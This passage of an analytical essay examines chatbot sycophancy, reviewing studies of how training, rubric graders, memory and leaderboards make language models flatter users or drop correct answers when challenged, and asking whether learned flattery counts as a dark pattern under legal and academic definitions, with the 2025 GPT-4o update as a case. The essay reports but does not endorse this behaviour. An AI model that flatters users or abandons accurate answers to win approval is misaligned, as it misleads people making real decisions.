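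Retraining can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the five on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. They suggest warmth may increase errors because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other, and a model that learns warmth from human text also learns this avoidance.

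This result affects how much of a chatbot's flattery counts as designed. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and companion apps go much further. A company that trains a model this way intends the warmth, even if it never wanted the agreement that came with it.

Training can also produce flattery when developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and another copy on a rubric for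 the opposite value. The models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposite values and 37.9% after training with a neutral grader.

The effect is small, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. But a rubric differs from a set of thumbs-up ratings in that anyone at the company can read it before training starts and see that it rewards agreement.

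### Sycophancy before preference training

Ye and colleagues note that recent research largely treats sycophancy as arising from training on human feedback. But that training comes after a base model has learned to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) from each of these stages.

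In all nine combinations of test and model, the fine-tuned copy already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as the copy also trained on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest increases came earlier, during fine-tuning. On ELEPHANT, which uses personal advice, the base models scored 41–53% and the fine-tuned ones 75–84%. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that developers' choice of training data may matter more than what users like.

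Human ratings could still be part of the cause. OpenAI says that humans or existing models wrote the example answers it uses in fine-tuning. If an existing model learned to flatter from ratings, a new model trained to imitate it would learn to flatter too. These open models also weren't trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of a popular chatbot, so we can't use them to determine how such ratings affected GPT-4o.

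Researchers disagree about which training stage produces sycophancy partly because they test different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five families and measured the probability of each option. If the prompt contained a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted towards B. They shifted more if the prompt attributed the claim to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong, and later training mostly preserved this ranking. Some of the shift does not come from deference, since just mentioning option B had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement.

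Giving way to a user's objections had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In Tülu 3 this was worst right after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage of training.

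Yang and colleagues, on the other hand, found that base models gave way to rebuttals more often than fine-tuned ones. The rebuttals became more elaborate each round and ended with citations, so the base models may have been responding to apparent evidence. Yao and colleagues objected without offering a reason or an alternative, so theirs is the better test of whether a model gives way merely because someone objects.

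*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) argues that the preference stage contributes to sycophancy, at least in OLMo 3. At that stage, the model learns from pairs of answers, moving towards one and away from the other. When the researchers trained it only to imitate the better answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much. All six methods that used both answers produced at least the full rise. Removing up to 60,000 examples that seemed responsible had little effect, which suggests that developers can't always fix the problem by deleting flattering answers. The increases Yang and colleagues measured at this stage were also mostly in OLMo 3, though they were only 2–4 points.

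### Memory and public rankings

A chatbot's memory can make sycophancy worse after training has finished. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user in front of the question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the information about the user and not just to a longer prompt. The users were synthetic, and real memories are often patchier than these profiles, so the experiment doesn't show how much memory contributed to the flattery of April 2025.

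Competition on public leaderboards is also a plausible cause of sycophancy, but there is much less evidence for it. Chatbot Arena voters, whose votes decide the LM Arena ranking, favour agreeable answers slightly in general and strongly in some situations. However, no study seems to have shown that competing for a higher rank made any particular model more sycophantic.

### Telling the causes apart

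These causes can operate together. Pretraining text may explain why chatbots in general tend to side with the user, but it doesn't explain well why one version of GPT-4o flattered people so much more than the version before it. More likely causes of that increase are a change in the rewards and the changes to memory and data that OpenAI made at the same time.

The cleanest test of whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cause flattery would be to train two copies of the same fine-tuned model identically, except that only one gets the ratings. If both flattered users equally, the ratings would not be the cause, and the developer could next test the fine-tuning examples by replacing the flattering ones and training again. Only a company that holds such ratings can run this experiment on its own chatbot, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

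Other causes are easier to isolate. A developer can delete the instructions about tone, or switch off memory, and ask the same model the same questions again. To test the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, researchers could ask other people to rate the same answers and compare the ratings. To isolate the effect of leaderboards, they would need to compare model versions that a company tuned for the ranking with otherwise similar versions that it didn't.

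Any of these tests would have to measure praise as well as agreement. Nearly all the experiments on causes concern position sycophancy, whereas many of the complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 were about person sycophancy. ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring praise, since it measures emotional validation, but a chatbot can validate someone's feelings without praising them.

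## Definitions that require intent and definitions that look at effects

Training can teach a chatbot to flatter people even though nobody at the company asked for it. Whether this flattery is a dark pattern depends partly on the definition. An intent-based definition covers only designs meant to mislead or steer people, while an effect-based definition covers any design that impairs users' choices, whether or not anyone meant it to.

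A hidden cancellation page usually counts as a dark pattern under either kind of definition, because a company that hides the page usually means to keep its customers and does keep some of them. Flattery that a model learns in training may also keep customers without anyone intending it to, so it can count under a definition that looks at effects but not under one that requires intent.

### The wording of the main definitions

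Early definitions focused on the designer. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018), one of the first academic classifications, followed Brignull in describing dark patterns as something designers do with their knowledge of psychology. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reported on a search of about 11,000 shopping websites with an automated crawler. A crawler can record a countdown timer but not why someone added it, and the paper's definition doesn't mention the designer's intent.

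Public bodies then wrote their own definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published one in *Dark Commercial Patterns* (2022), and staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used another in *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022). The California Consumer Privacy Act defines the term for privacy choices. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces on online platforms, and recital 67, in the Act's preamble, describes what counts as a dark pattern. The table separates each definition's wording about the maker from its wording about the user.

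| Definition | Words about intent | Words about effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brignull (2010) | Designs that "are not mistakes", crafted to trick people | People do things they would not otherwise do |
| Gray and colleagues (2018) | "designers use their knowledge of human behavior" | "not in the user's best interest" |
| Mathur and colleagues (2019) | None, unless "deceiving" implies it | "unintended and potentially harmful decisions" |
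| OECD (2022) | None in the main clause | "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice" |
| FTC staff (2022) | "trick or manipulate" | "choices they would not otherwise have made" |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | "designed or manipulated" | "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice" |
| Digital Services Act, recital 67 | "on purpose" | "or in effect" |

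The words "unintended" and "designed" are easy to misread in these definitions. Mathur and colleagues use "unintended" to describe the user's decision. Someone who buys travel insurance by accident has made an unintended purchase, whatever the airline wanted. In the California Act, "designed" goes with the phrase "with the substantial effect of", so it doesn't imply a purpose. An architect can design a station with the effect of confusing travellers without meaning to confuse them.

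"Trick" is harder to read as describing only an effect, because people normally trick each other on purpose. The FTC staff's definition offers "manipulate" as an alternative, but philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. The definition therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Recital 67 is the clearest of the official texts because it covers practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A recital only helps courts interpret a law and isn't a rule. But Article 25, which is a rule, applies to how companies "design, organise or operate" their interfaces, and a company can operate a chatbot that flatters users even if it didn't design the chatbot to do so.

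A definition can also depend on what the designer knows, which falls between intent and effect. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) quotes Luguri and Strahilevitz, who define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", obstruct their preferences or manipulate them. A designer can know that a form confuses people without wanting it to.

*What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) reviews competing definitions of dark patterns and finds that they reflect a group of related concerns rather than a single concept. These concerns are about the interface, its influence on people, the designer's role, and who gains or loses. The paper argues that researchers should say which values a design violates. Its possible tests include welfare, meaning whether people lose things such as money, time or privacy, and autonomy, meaning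 whether people can still choose according to their own preferences.

Neither the welfare test nor the autonomy test depends on what the developer wanted, but the two can give different results. If a phone company secretly moves its customers to a cheaper plan, the customers save money but lose a choice. For flattery, the welfare test is whether it caused harm, such as savings lost on a bad business idea. The autonomy test is whether the praise kept someone from judging the idea for themselves, even if the business succeeded.

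Gray has also moved away from treating dark patterns as the work of a scheming designer. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) cites a 2026 paper in which he argues that they can emerge from the "interplay of platform business models, user goals, interface architectures, and human limitations", which would mean that nobody has to plan the pattern as a whole.

### California's rule on effects that a business knows about

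The California Act leaves further details to regulation. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) provides these in section 7004 of its regulations, as amended from 1 January 2026. The section covers how people make privacy requests, such as telling a company not to sell their data, and how companies obtain consent to use that data. It prohibits, for instance, double negatives and a "yes" button larger or brighter than the "no" button. Agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent.

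Under subsection (c), an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of "substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The business's intent is a factor to consider, but is "not determinative". If a business didn't intend the effect but "knows of and does not remedy" an interface that has it, the interface "is still a dark pattern".

Suppose a software update accidentally breaks a shop's opt-out link, so that it leads back to the page the customer started from. Nobody at the shop notices for two weeks. Then complaints arrive, and a manager who sees that fewer people are opting out decides not to fix the link. From then on, the shop can't defend itself by saying the fault began as an accident. The regulation contains a very similar example, in which a business that knows of circular or broken links and doesn't fix them "may be in violation".

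The first two weeks are less clear. The first sentence, read alone, makes the broken link a dark pattern from the start. A law-firm summary of the agency's 2024 position, published on JD Supra, supports this reading. It puts "Effect Over Intent" and counts an interface as a dark pattern even if the business never meant to deceive. But if effect alone always decided the question, the regulation wouldn't need to make intent a factor or add a sentence about knowledge. A more cautious reading is that a business's innocence can count in its favour until it learns of the problem.

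The agency has made this rule firmer. Under the older text, reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, an interface that a business knew about and didn't fix "may still be a dark pattern". The new wording changes "may still be" to "is still", which leaves much less room for argument. California's Office of Administrative Law had approved the change by 23 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations*.

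The revision also dropped a sentence under which a business's "deliberate ignorance" of an interface's effect could count against it. However, the agency also changed "should" to "must" in a line about businesses testing their methods for privacy requests and consent to make sure that they work and don't undermine people's choices. A company that stays ignorant by never testing may therefore break another part of the same section.

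Section 7004 covers privacy requests and requests for consent, so it doesn't regulate ordinary flattery, such as a chatbot praising someone's short story. The rule would come closer to applying if a chatbot flattered someone into letting the company use their conversations for advertising, though a court might first have to decide whether a chatbot's words are part of a "user interface".

Still, the rule offers a model for behaviour that nobody intended, because it focuses on what the company did once it knew about the behaviour, rather than why it arose. Applied by analogy to the GPT-4o update, the rule makes the disputed Slack channel important, since the messages could show what OpenAI's staff knew before the launch. OpenAI began removing the update within days of the complaints, which looks like a remedy. But it then kept the late-March version, which Altman had also publicly called too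 flattering.

Even that wouldn't satisfy the rule. Someone would have to show that the flattery substantially impaired people's choices and that OpenAI knew it did. Altman's complaint that the model was "annoying" shows he knew about the flattery, but not that he knew of any such effect on users' choices.

### How studies of chatbots treat intent

Researchers who list sycophancy among the dark patterns of chatbots generally accept that it can arise unintentionally, but they tend to describe it in words that imply a purpose.

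An early example is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 660 prompts for testing language models. It describes dark patterns as design practices that manipulate users against their intention, "often due to profit incentives". Sycophancy is one of its six categories and covers answers in which a chatbot displays "even slight dishonesty in order to reinforce the user's echo chambers". The words "in order to" suggest a motive, but the judges, three of the 14 language models tested, couldn't look for one because they saw only the prompt and the answer.

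They couldn't look for an effect either, because no real user took part. The benchmark measures the models' behaviour, and readers have to infer any effect on people's choices. The judges found sycophancy in 13% of conversations, the lowest rate of any category, ranging from 1% for Claude 3 Opus to 32% for Mistral 7B. The sycophancy prompts were invitations to endorse conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth, so this low rate applies to a rather blatant kind of position sycophancy and is little evidence about praise. Ingratiating behaviour belongs partly to another category, "user retention", which the judges found in 77% of conversations, though the prompts for that category were deliberate requests for friendship and emotional support.

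Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products. The benchmark can't establish this, because a model's answers look the same whether or not anyone intended the preference. A model made by Meta may rank Meta's own model first because someone trained it to, or because it picked up the preference from its training data.

Shi and colleagues define LLM dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive strategies in conversation, "whether intentionally designed or emergent", that lead people to beliefs, decisions or behaviour they might not otherwise adopt. Their list has separate entries for "excessive flattery" and "sycophantic agreement", which roughly match person and position sycophancy. They compare both to confirmshaming, a familiar dark pattern in which a website makes people feel bad about declining an offer, and argue that a chatbot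 can exert similar pressure through praise.

In an earlier version of their paper, the defining property is "manipulative steering", explained as predictably moving users away from their own interests, which is an effect. The third version still covers emergent behaviour but also mentions preserving the concept's focus on "manipulative intent".

When the behaviour is emergent, it is hard to see whose intent the definition could refer to. Shi and colleagues say they don't attribute intent to the model, and they accept that flattery can be an unintended by-product of training on human feedback. They trace the manipulative quality to design choices and training processes, and point out that the answers can work as manipulation from the user's perspective. The definition makes most sense if it is read as being about effects, with the reference to intent left over from the older concept.

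In May 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, published the study by Joshi and colleagues, who searched earlier research for dark patterns that could apply to chatbots and arrived at 37, including sycophancy. They take the user's perspective and include patterns that result from "intentional or unintentional choices". Most of the patterns have precedents on websites, in games or in apps, but Joshi and colleagues describe sycophancy as new because it comes from a language model whose behaviour developers can't fully predict.

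They place sycophancy under "False Social and Emotional Connection", next to chatbots that pretend to have feelings, and call it "a structural tendency to privilege agreement over accuracy". This phrase fits learned behaviour well because it doesn't mention a purpose. But they also write that chatbots agree with users "in order to be perceived as more likable", which implies a purpose.

Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between companies' chatbots show that dark patterns often result from design choices, even if no designer chose the particular behaviour. Kran and colleagues draw a similar conclusion because models from the same company tend to have similar scores. If one company's chatbot flatters much less than another's, developers have some control over how much their chatbots flatter. That is a reason to expect them to address flattery, but it isn't evidence that any of them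 wanted it.

Joshi and colleagues do not claim that all 37 patterns in the CDT study are illegal. In footnotes, they distinguish their broad use of the term from narrower legal uses, which concern unfair or deceptive practices that lead people to hand over something of value, such as money or data. They also accept that some patterns aren't harmful by themselves and that users may want them. They give a few examples of patterns that companies should avoid entirely, such as targeting users when they are vulnerable, but sycophancy isn't among them.

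### The case for requiring intent

A definition that requires intent separates trickery from bad design, which need different responses. Knowing why a bad design exists helps to predict what will happen after someone objects. If a cancellation page is confusing because its designer was careless, the company may welcome a complaint and fix the page. If the page is confusing because confusion makes the company money, the company has a reason to resist, and when a regulator forces it to change the page, it may hide the next button somewhere else.

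A narrow definition also keeps Brignull's original meaning. If "dark pattern" comes to include mistakes, people will need another word for deliberate tricks.

The term "dark pattern" is also an accusation. OpenAI's engineers may have combined several changes that looked useful and ended up with a sycophantic model that none of them wanted. It seems unfair to apply the same term to their work as to a form that someone wrote to confuse people. If the accusation becomes routine, people will also take it less seriously when a company deserves it.

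These are good reasons to distinguish deliberate dark patterns from accidental ones, but weaker reasons to exclude accidental ones altogether. Companies can now automate the search for the design that works best. Reinforcement learning on users' ratings produces wording as well as selecting it, whereas an A/B test only chooses among versions that someone wrote. Under a strict intent requirement, a company would be safer from accusations of using dark patterns the more of its design it left to automated optimisation, even if its users were equally misled.

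Intent is also hard to prove. Outsiders have learned about OpenAI's intentions in April 2025 from the company's own posts and from employees, most of whom spoke anonymously. Unlike state attorneys general, users and academic researchers can't subpoena internal messages.

### The case for looking at effects

A customer who can't find the cancellation page pays for another month whether the company hid the page on purpose or designed the site badly. If the concept of a dark pattern is meant to protect people's choices, why a design interferes with those choices matters less than whether it does. An effect-based definition also gives the company a reason to fix a harmful design before anyone has established who is to blame.

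Outsiders can often measure a design's effects by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing what people do. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns this way, without needing a company's internal emails. Shi and colleagues report that the mild versions more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Aggressive versions provoked a backlash, but people often didn't notice the mild ones.

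A similar experiment is possible with chatbots, though the result would be harder to interpret. With a sign-up form, the company wants one outcome, and an experimenter can count how often it happens. Flattery seldom leads people to one particular action. Someone whose restaurant plan is called brilliant by a chatbot might take out a bank loan, have a pleasant evening or keep chatting for another hour. The experimenter has to decide which of these effects matters, then compare people who were flattered with people who got a candid answer.

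Asking users whether they feel manipulated is a poor substitute, because people may be affected by an influence they don't notice. Shi and colleagues showed 34 adults pairs of answers, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. They readily objected to sexual role-play, false authority and intrusions on privacy, but often missed flattery or took it for normal chatbot behaviour. Some who noticed a dark pattern liked the answer anyway because it was comforting or entertaining. All the participants were under 30 and most had been to university or were studying, so other groups may react differently.

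So effects aren't always easy to prove, particularly for flattery. The advantage over intent is that independent researchers can at least collect the evidence.

### Whether everything becomes a dark pattern

Critics can reasonably worry that effect-based definitions are too broad. Advertisements change what people buy, and badly written forms lead people to tick the wrong box. If effect alone is enough, every persuasive or confusing product seems to count as a dark pattern.

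Persuasion is the easier half of the problem because the legal definitions cover only effects that subvert or impair people's ability to choose, and in California and the EU these effects must be substantial or material. An honest advertisement for a light bicycle gives people a reason to buy it that they can check and ignore, while a countdown clock on an offer that never expires gives them a false reason. Under Recital 67, lawful advertising isn't a dark pattern merely because it is advertising.

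Defaults are harder to classify. ACM (2023) cites Thaler and Sunstein's idea of a "nudge", which steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. The standard example is a retirement savings plan that enrols employees unless they opt out. Many more employees save because people rarely change a default, but those who don't want the plan can leave it. Preselecting a financial incentive programme on a privacy form works through the same inertia, but under California's regulation, a business that does this has failed to offer an equal choice.

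One difference is that the pension default benefits the saver, whereas the preselected box may benefit the company. Mathur and colleagues' 2019 definition covers only design choices that benefit the online service. This condition excludes well-meant nudges and many blunders without requiring proof of intent. For example, a confusing checkout that drives customers away would not count as a dark pattern. Flattery could meet the condition if it brings people back, as four OpenAI employees said the April model did in tests.

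Confusing products are the harder case. A form that stops thousands of people from opting out impairs their choices even if its author was merely incompetent, so anyone who defines dark patterns by their effects has to accept that it can be one. This goes beyond Brignull's original meaning. California's sentence about knowledge makes the result easier to accept, because the charge is clearest against a business that knows about the confusion and hasn't fixed it.

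Lists of dark patterns in chatbots dilute the term in a different way, by including behaviours that don't necessarily steer the user. Kran and colleagues include "harmful generation", such as writing a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets when a user asks for one. The essay could do a lot of damage, but the chatbot hasn't steered the user, who asked for it. The judges found this behaviour in 55% of conversations, so it also raises the overall figure for dark patterns, which is 48%. Joshi and colleagues count hallucinations (false statements made with confidence), although these are often errors that don't push the user towards anything in particular.

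Adding an intent requirement wouldn't fully solve this. A company could deliberately let its chatbot write essays about starvation diets without steering the person who asked for one. These categories stretch the term because they include behaviour that doesn't steer people's choices, so the better remedy is to limit the term to behaviour that does.

The same condition limits how much flattery an effect-based definition covers. A chatbot that opens with "great question" probably doesn't impair anyone's judgment. But a chatbot that calls a mediocre business plan excellent just before someone invests their savings gives them a false reason for an important decision, much as the fake countdown does. An effect-based definition could include the praise for the plan and exclude the opening, though many answers would fall between the two.

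### The definitions applied to learned flattery

The table covers the case where training produced the flattery and nobody at the company asked for it. A "yes" means that the behaviour fits the definition's wording, not that it breaks a law.

| Definition | Is learned flattery a dark pattern? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Brignull (2010) | No | Someone would have to have crafted the flattery to trick people |
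| Gray and colleagues (2018) | Not as it first emerges | Whether designers later use it deliberately for its pull on users |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz | Not at first | Whether designers know that it confuses or manipulates people |
| Mathur and colleagues (2019) | Possibly | Whether it benefits the service and leads users into unintended, potentially harmful decisions |
| OECD (2022) | Yes, if it has the effect | Whether it subverts or impairs consumers' choices |
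| FTC staff (2022) | Unclear | Whether a company can "trick or manipulate" people without meaning to |
| California Act and section 7004(c), by analogy | Yes, if the effect is substantial | Most clearly, whether the business knows of the effect and leaves it in place |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 and recital 67, by analogy | Yes, if the effect is material | Whether it distorts or impairs free and informed decisions |
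| Kran and colleagues | Yes for dishonest agreement, less clearly for praise | Whether the answer reinforces the user's mistaken beliefs |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes, for both agreement and praise | Whether it steers users towards beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes, chiefly for agreement | Whether the chatbot puts agreement ahead of accuracy |

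## What counts as intent when a behaviour is learned

The case against calling learned flattery a dark pattern fits into three lines:

1. A design is a dark pattern only if someone means it to mislead or steer users.
2. Nobody meant the chatbot to flatter its users.
3. So the chatbot's flattery is not a dark pattern.

After Goedecke called sycophancy the first LLM dark pattern, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that AI companies hadn't intended the flattery and that it was just an emergent behaviour. If both claims are true, sycophancy isn't a dark pattern, but Goedecke rejects both.

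### Goedecke's two replies

Goedecke argues that dark patterns can be accidental. If the "unsubscribe" button on his product AutoDeck breaks, he writes, the user doesn't care whether the fault is deliberate. But his post also defines dark patterns as interfaces "designed to trick users", so he has to drop that definition and judge designs by their effects. He would then need evidence about users, but none about what OpenAI's staff intended. He could count the people who click the broken button and are still billed. For flattery, he would have to show that it left people less able to choose well than a candid answer would have.

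One difference between the broken button and flattery supports Goedecke's argument. A bug can break a sign-up page as easily as an unsubscribe button, so whether the company profits is luck. When training reinforces flattery because people rate it highly, the flattery doesn't please customers by luck, even if nobody planned it.

Goedecke disputes the second premise, arguing that sycophancy is "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention". In his view, companies first made models that please users without intending to, by training on human ratings, but now do it on purpose to win on leaderboards such as LM Arena.

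That is a claim about what people at the companies wanted, so he needs evidence from inside the companies, such as a memo or a choice between two versions that managers knew differed mainly in flattery. A company's behaviour can also be evidence of intent. Brignull's *When Persuasion Becomes Deception* describes the fashion retailer JustFab, which critics accused in 2013 of tricking American shoppers into monthly subscriptions. In Germany, where consumer law was stricter, its website was clear and honest. If the accusation was right, the German site shows that JustFab knew how to avoid the trick.

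Nobody has published evidence this revealing about a chatbot. OpenAI wrote that its April update pleased users "in ways that were not intended". Enrique Cortés-Rello, the director of AI Hub, told Expansión (*¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír*, 2026) that there is no evidence that developers designed models specifically to keep users hooked. He attributes the flattery to the training text, which reflects people's desire to please each other.

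The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reads the New York Times investigation as suggesting that OpenAI systematically optimised ChatGPT for retention. This would support Goedecke, but the Times reported only that return visits were a measure of success and that the flattering version did well on them. Eight US states are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), and internal documents may come out in court.

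The evidence so far shows that managers deliberately pursued approval and return visits, but not that they meant the chatbot to flatter people. Even deliberate flattery wouldn't settle the matter under the first premise, because a developer might want a chatbot to praise people to be pleasant, without wanting to mislead them.

### From purpose to accident

"Nobody meant it" can describe very different states of mind. The Model Penal Code of 1962, which influenced the criminal law of many American states, distinguishes four, and a blameless accident is a fifth possibility. Suppose a shop's customers can no longer find the link to cancel their subscriptions.

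- **Purpose:** the manager hid the link so that customers would keep paying.
- **Knowledge:** the manager moved the link to make room for an advertisement, practically certain that many customers would no longer find it.
- **Recklessness:** the manager saw a serious risk that customers wouldn't find it and moved it anyway, without a good enough reason.
- **Negligence:** the manager never thought about the risk, but a reasonable manager would have.
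- **Blameless accident:** a browser update hid the link in a way that no reasonable manager could have foreseen.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that separates an agent's purpose from the side effects it knows about. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so the money is part of his purpose. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, so the loss of her car is only a known side effect.

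The test also counts the means to an intended end as intended. If Bob needs petrol to start the fire, he intends to get petrol. Whether OpenAI's managers intended the flattery therefore depends on what they believed. If they thought users liked the April version because it flattered them, and released it to get that approval, then flattery was a means and they intended it. They didn't intend it if they thought users liked the version for its improved intelligence.

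Knowing that a chatbot flatters is also different from knowing that the flattery impairs anyone's judgment. The table uses the scale to describe states of mind in the GPT-4o episode, not to establish legal fault.

| Stage | Likely state of mind | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training on thumbs ratings | Negligence or recklessness about flattery | Whether the people who set the weights had the risk in mind |
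| Having no sycophancy test before launch | Negligence, possibly recklessness | Why the tests already in development weren't ready |
| Releasing HH in April | Negligence, recklessness or knowledge | Whether explicit warnings about flattery reached the people who decided |
| Returning to GG | Knowledge that it flattered, perhaps recklessness about the effects | What managers believed a milder flatterer would do to users |
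| Keeping GPT-4o available after August | Knowledge of harm to some users, by October at the latest | Whether they also knew that flattery caused the harm |
| Asking for more use of user signals in December | Recklessness, or reasonable care | Whether the new safeguards justified Altman's confidence |

The case for a blameless accident is strongest at the training stage, because several changes that look useful alone can surprise even careful engineers when combined. But the engineers might have expected the changes to make the model more sycophantic, if not by how much, since researchers had already published evidence that human ratings can reward sycophancy. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".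 Recklessness requires that the engineers who built the April update were aware of the risk, and her remark doesn't show that they were.

OpenAI's explanation sounds more like negligence. The company admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A repeat would be harder to excuse, because OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over worrying qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

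The return to GG resembles Bob's fire because OpenAI wanted the technical gains and accepted the flattery it knew came with them. No published evidence shows purpose at any stage, meaning that someone wanted users to be misled.

The first premise is plausible only if "means it to mislead" includes some mental states weaker than purpose. Otherwise, a manager who knowingly leaves customers unable to cancel, but only to make room for an advertisement, hasn't created a dark pattern. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. If this weaker requirement also applies to dark patterns, a company that wanted approval and was reckless about how its chatbot won it would meet the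 requirement.

VentureBeat reports that Kran, who led the work on DarkBench, also worries that the pursuit of profit and engagement may lead developers to "introduce or tolerate" sycophancy. Introducing it suggests purpose, but developers who never set out to make a chatbot flatter still tolerate it if they know about it and leave it alone.

### A banner that nobody designed

Carroll and colleagues describe deceptive designs as "generally manually crafted", but automated testing can produce one that no designer planned. Suppose a news site wants more visitors to accept tracking cookies. A designer supplies four wordings, five colours for the "Reject" button and three places to put it, and software shows the 60 combinations to visitors at random. The combination that gets the most visitors to accept has a pale grey "Reject" on a white background, underneath a long paragraph. The designer had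 added the grey to match the logo and never pictured that combination.

A consent banner chosen by testing can trick users even if nobody designed it to, but someone still decided that the version with the most acceptances would win, and someone kept it. Researchers have found that well under 1% of people would give informed consent to tracking if they had to opt in. A manager who knows this and sees 80% acceptance has good reason to examine the banner. Failing to do so may be negligent, but anyone who sees why the banner won and leaves it running is acting knowingly.

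If a search engine makes the word "Sponsored" smaller, more people will click on advertisements, partly because fewer people notice that they are advertisements. A test that measures only clicks could make this change look like an improvement, whether or not anybody wanted to deceive users, because it misses the loss of trust. Google once changed its labels in a way that made advertisements hard to distinguish from ordinary search results, and reversed the change after a backlash.

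Brignull warns that product owners find it easy to "defer responsibility" to A/B test results because testing feels scientific. He writes that they forget every design they test has some level of honesty built into it. If the goal is fewer cancellations, a design that hides the cancellation feature will win. His early website, Dark Patterns, aimed to help designers refuse "unethical requests" from clients and bosses. With the cookie banner, there is no such request to refuse, because the boss asks only for more acceptances and the software selects the design that gets them.

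The April update followed much the same course, but a chatbot is harder to inspect than a banner. A manager can read the whole banner in ten seconds, whereas a chatbot writes a different answer for every user, and its flattery is a tendency that shows up over many conversations. OpenAI's expert testers did have such conversations, so the comparison with the banner fits the release of the update better than the model's training.

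A common safeguard against such tricks is to add a long-term measure, such as whether users eventually leave. This might detect a cookie banner that annoys people, but not necessarily flattery, because users were reportedly more likely to return each day to the version that flattered them most.

### What flattery is for

The word "designed" in definitions of dark patterns usually implies a designer's purpose, but biologists also attribute purposes to things nobody designed, such as hearts, which are for pumping blood. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account of function that covers both hearts and tools. On his view, a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. The pale button is on the news site because it reduces refusals, so reducing refusals is its function, whatever the designer had in mind.

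Wright's account counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose and passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids this by requiring a history of copying, which the leak lacks. Hearts, by contrast, exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners leave descendants with the same kind of heart.

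Reinforcement learning has a history of this sort, because each high-scoring answer makes similar answers more likely. Millikan's account can also cover praise that no chatbot has written before. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no earlier chameleon had, but the pattern's purpose is still camouflage, because the mechanism that produced it spread by hiding chameleons. In the same way, the purpose of a new compliment can be to win approval.

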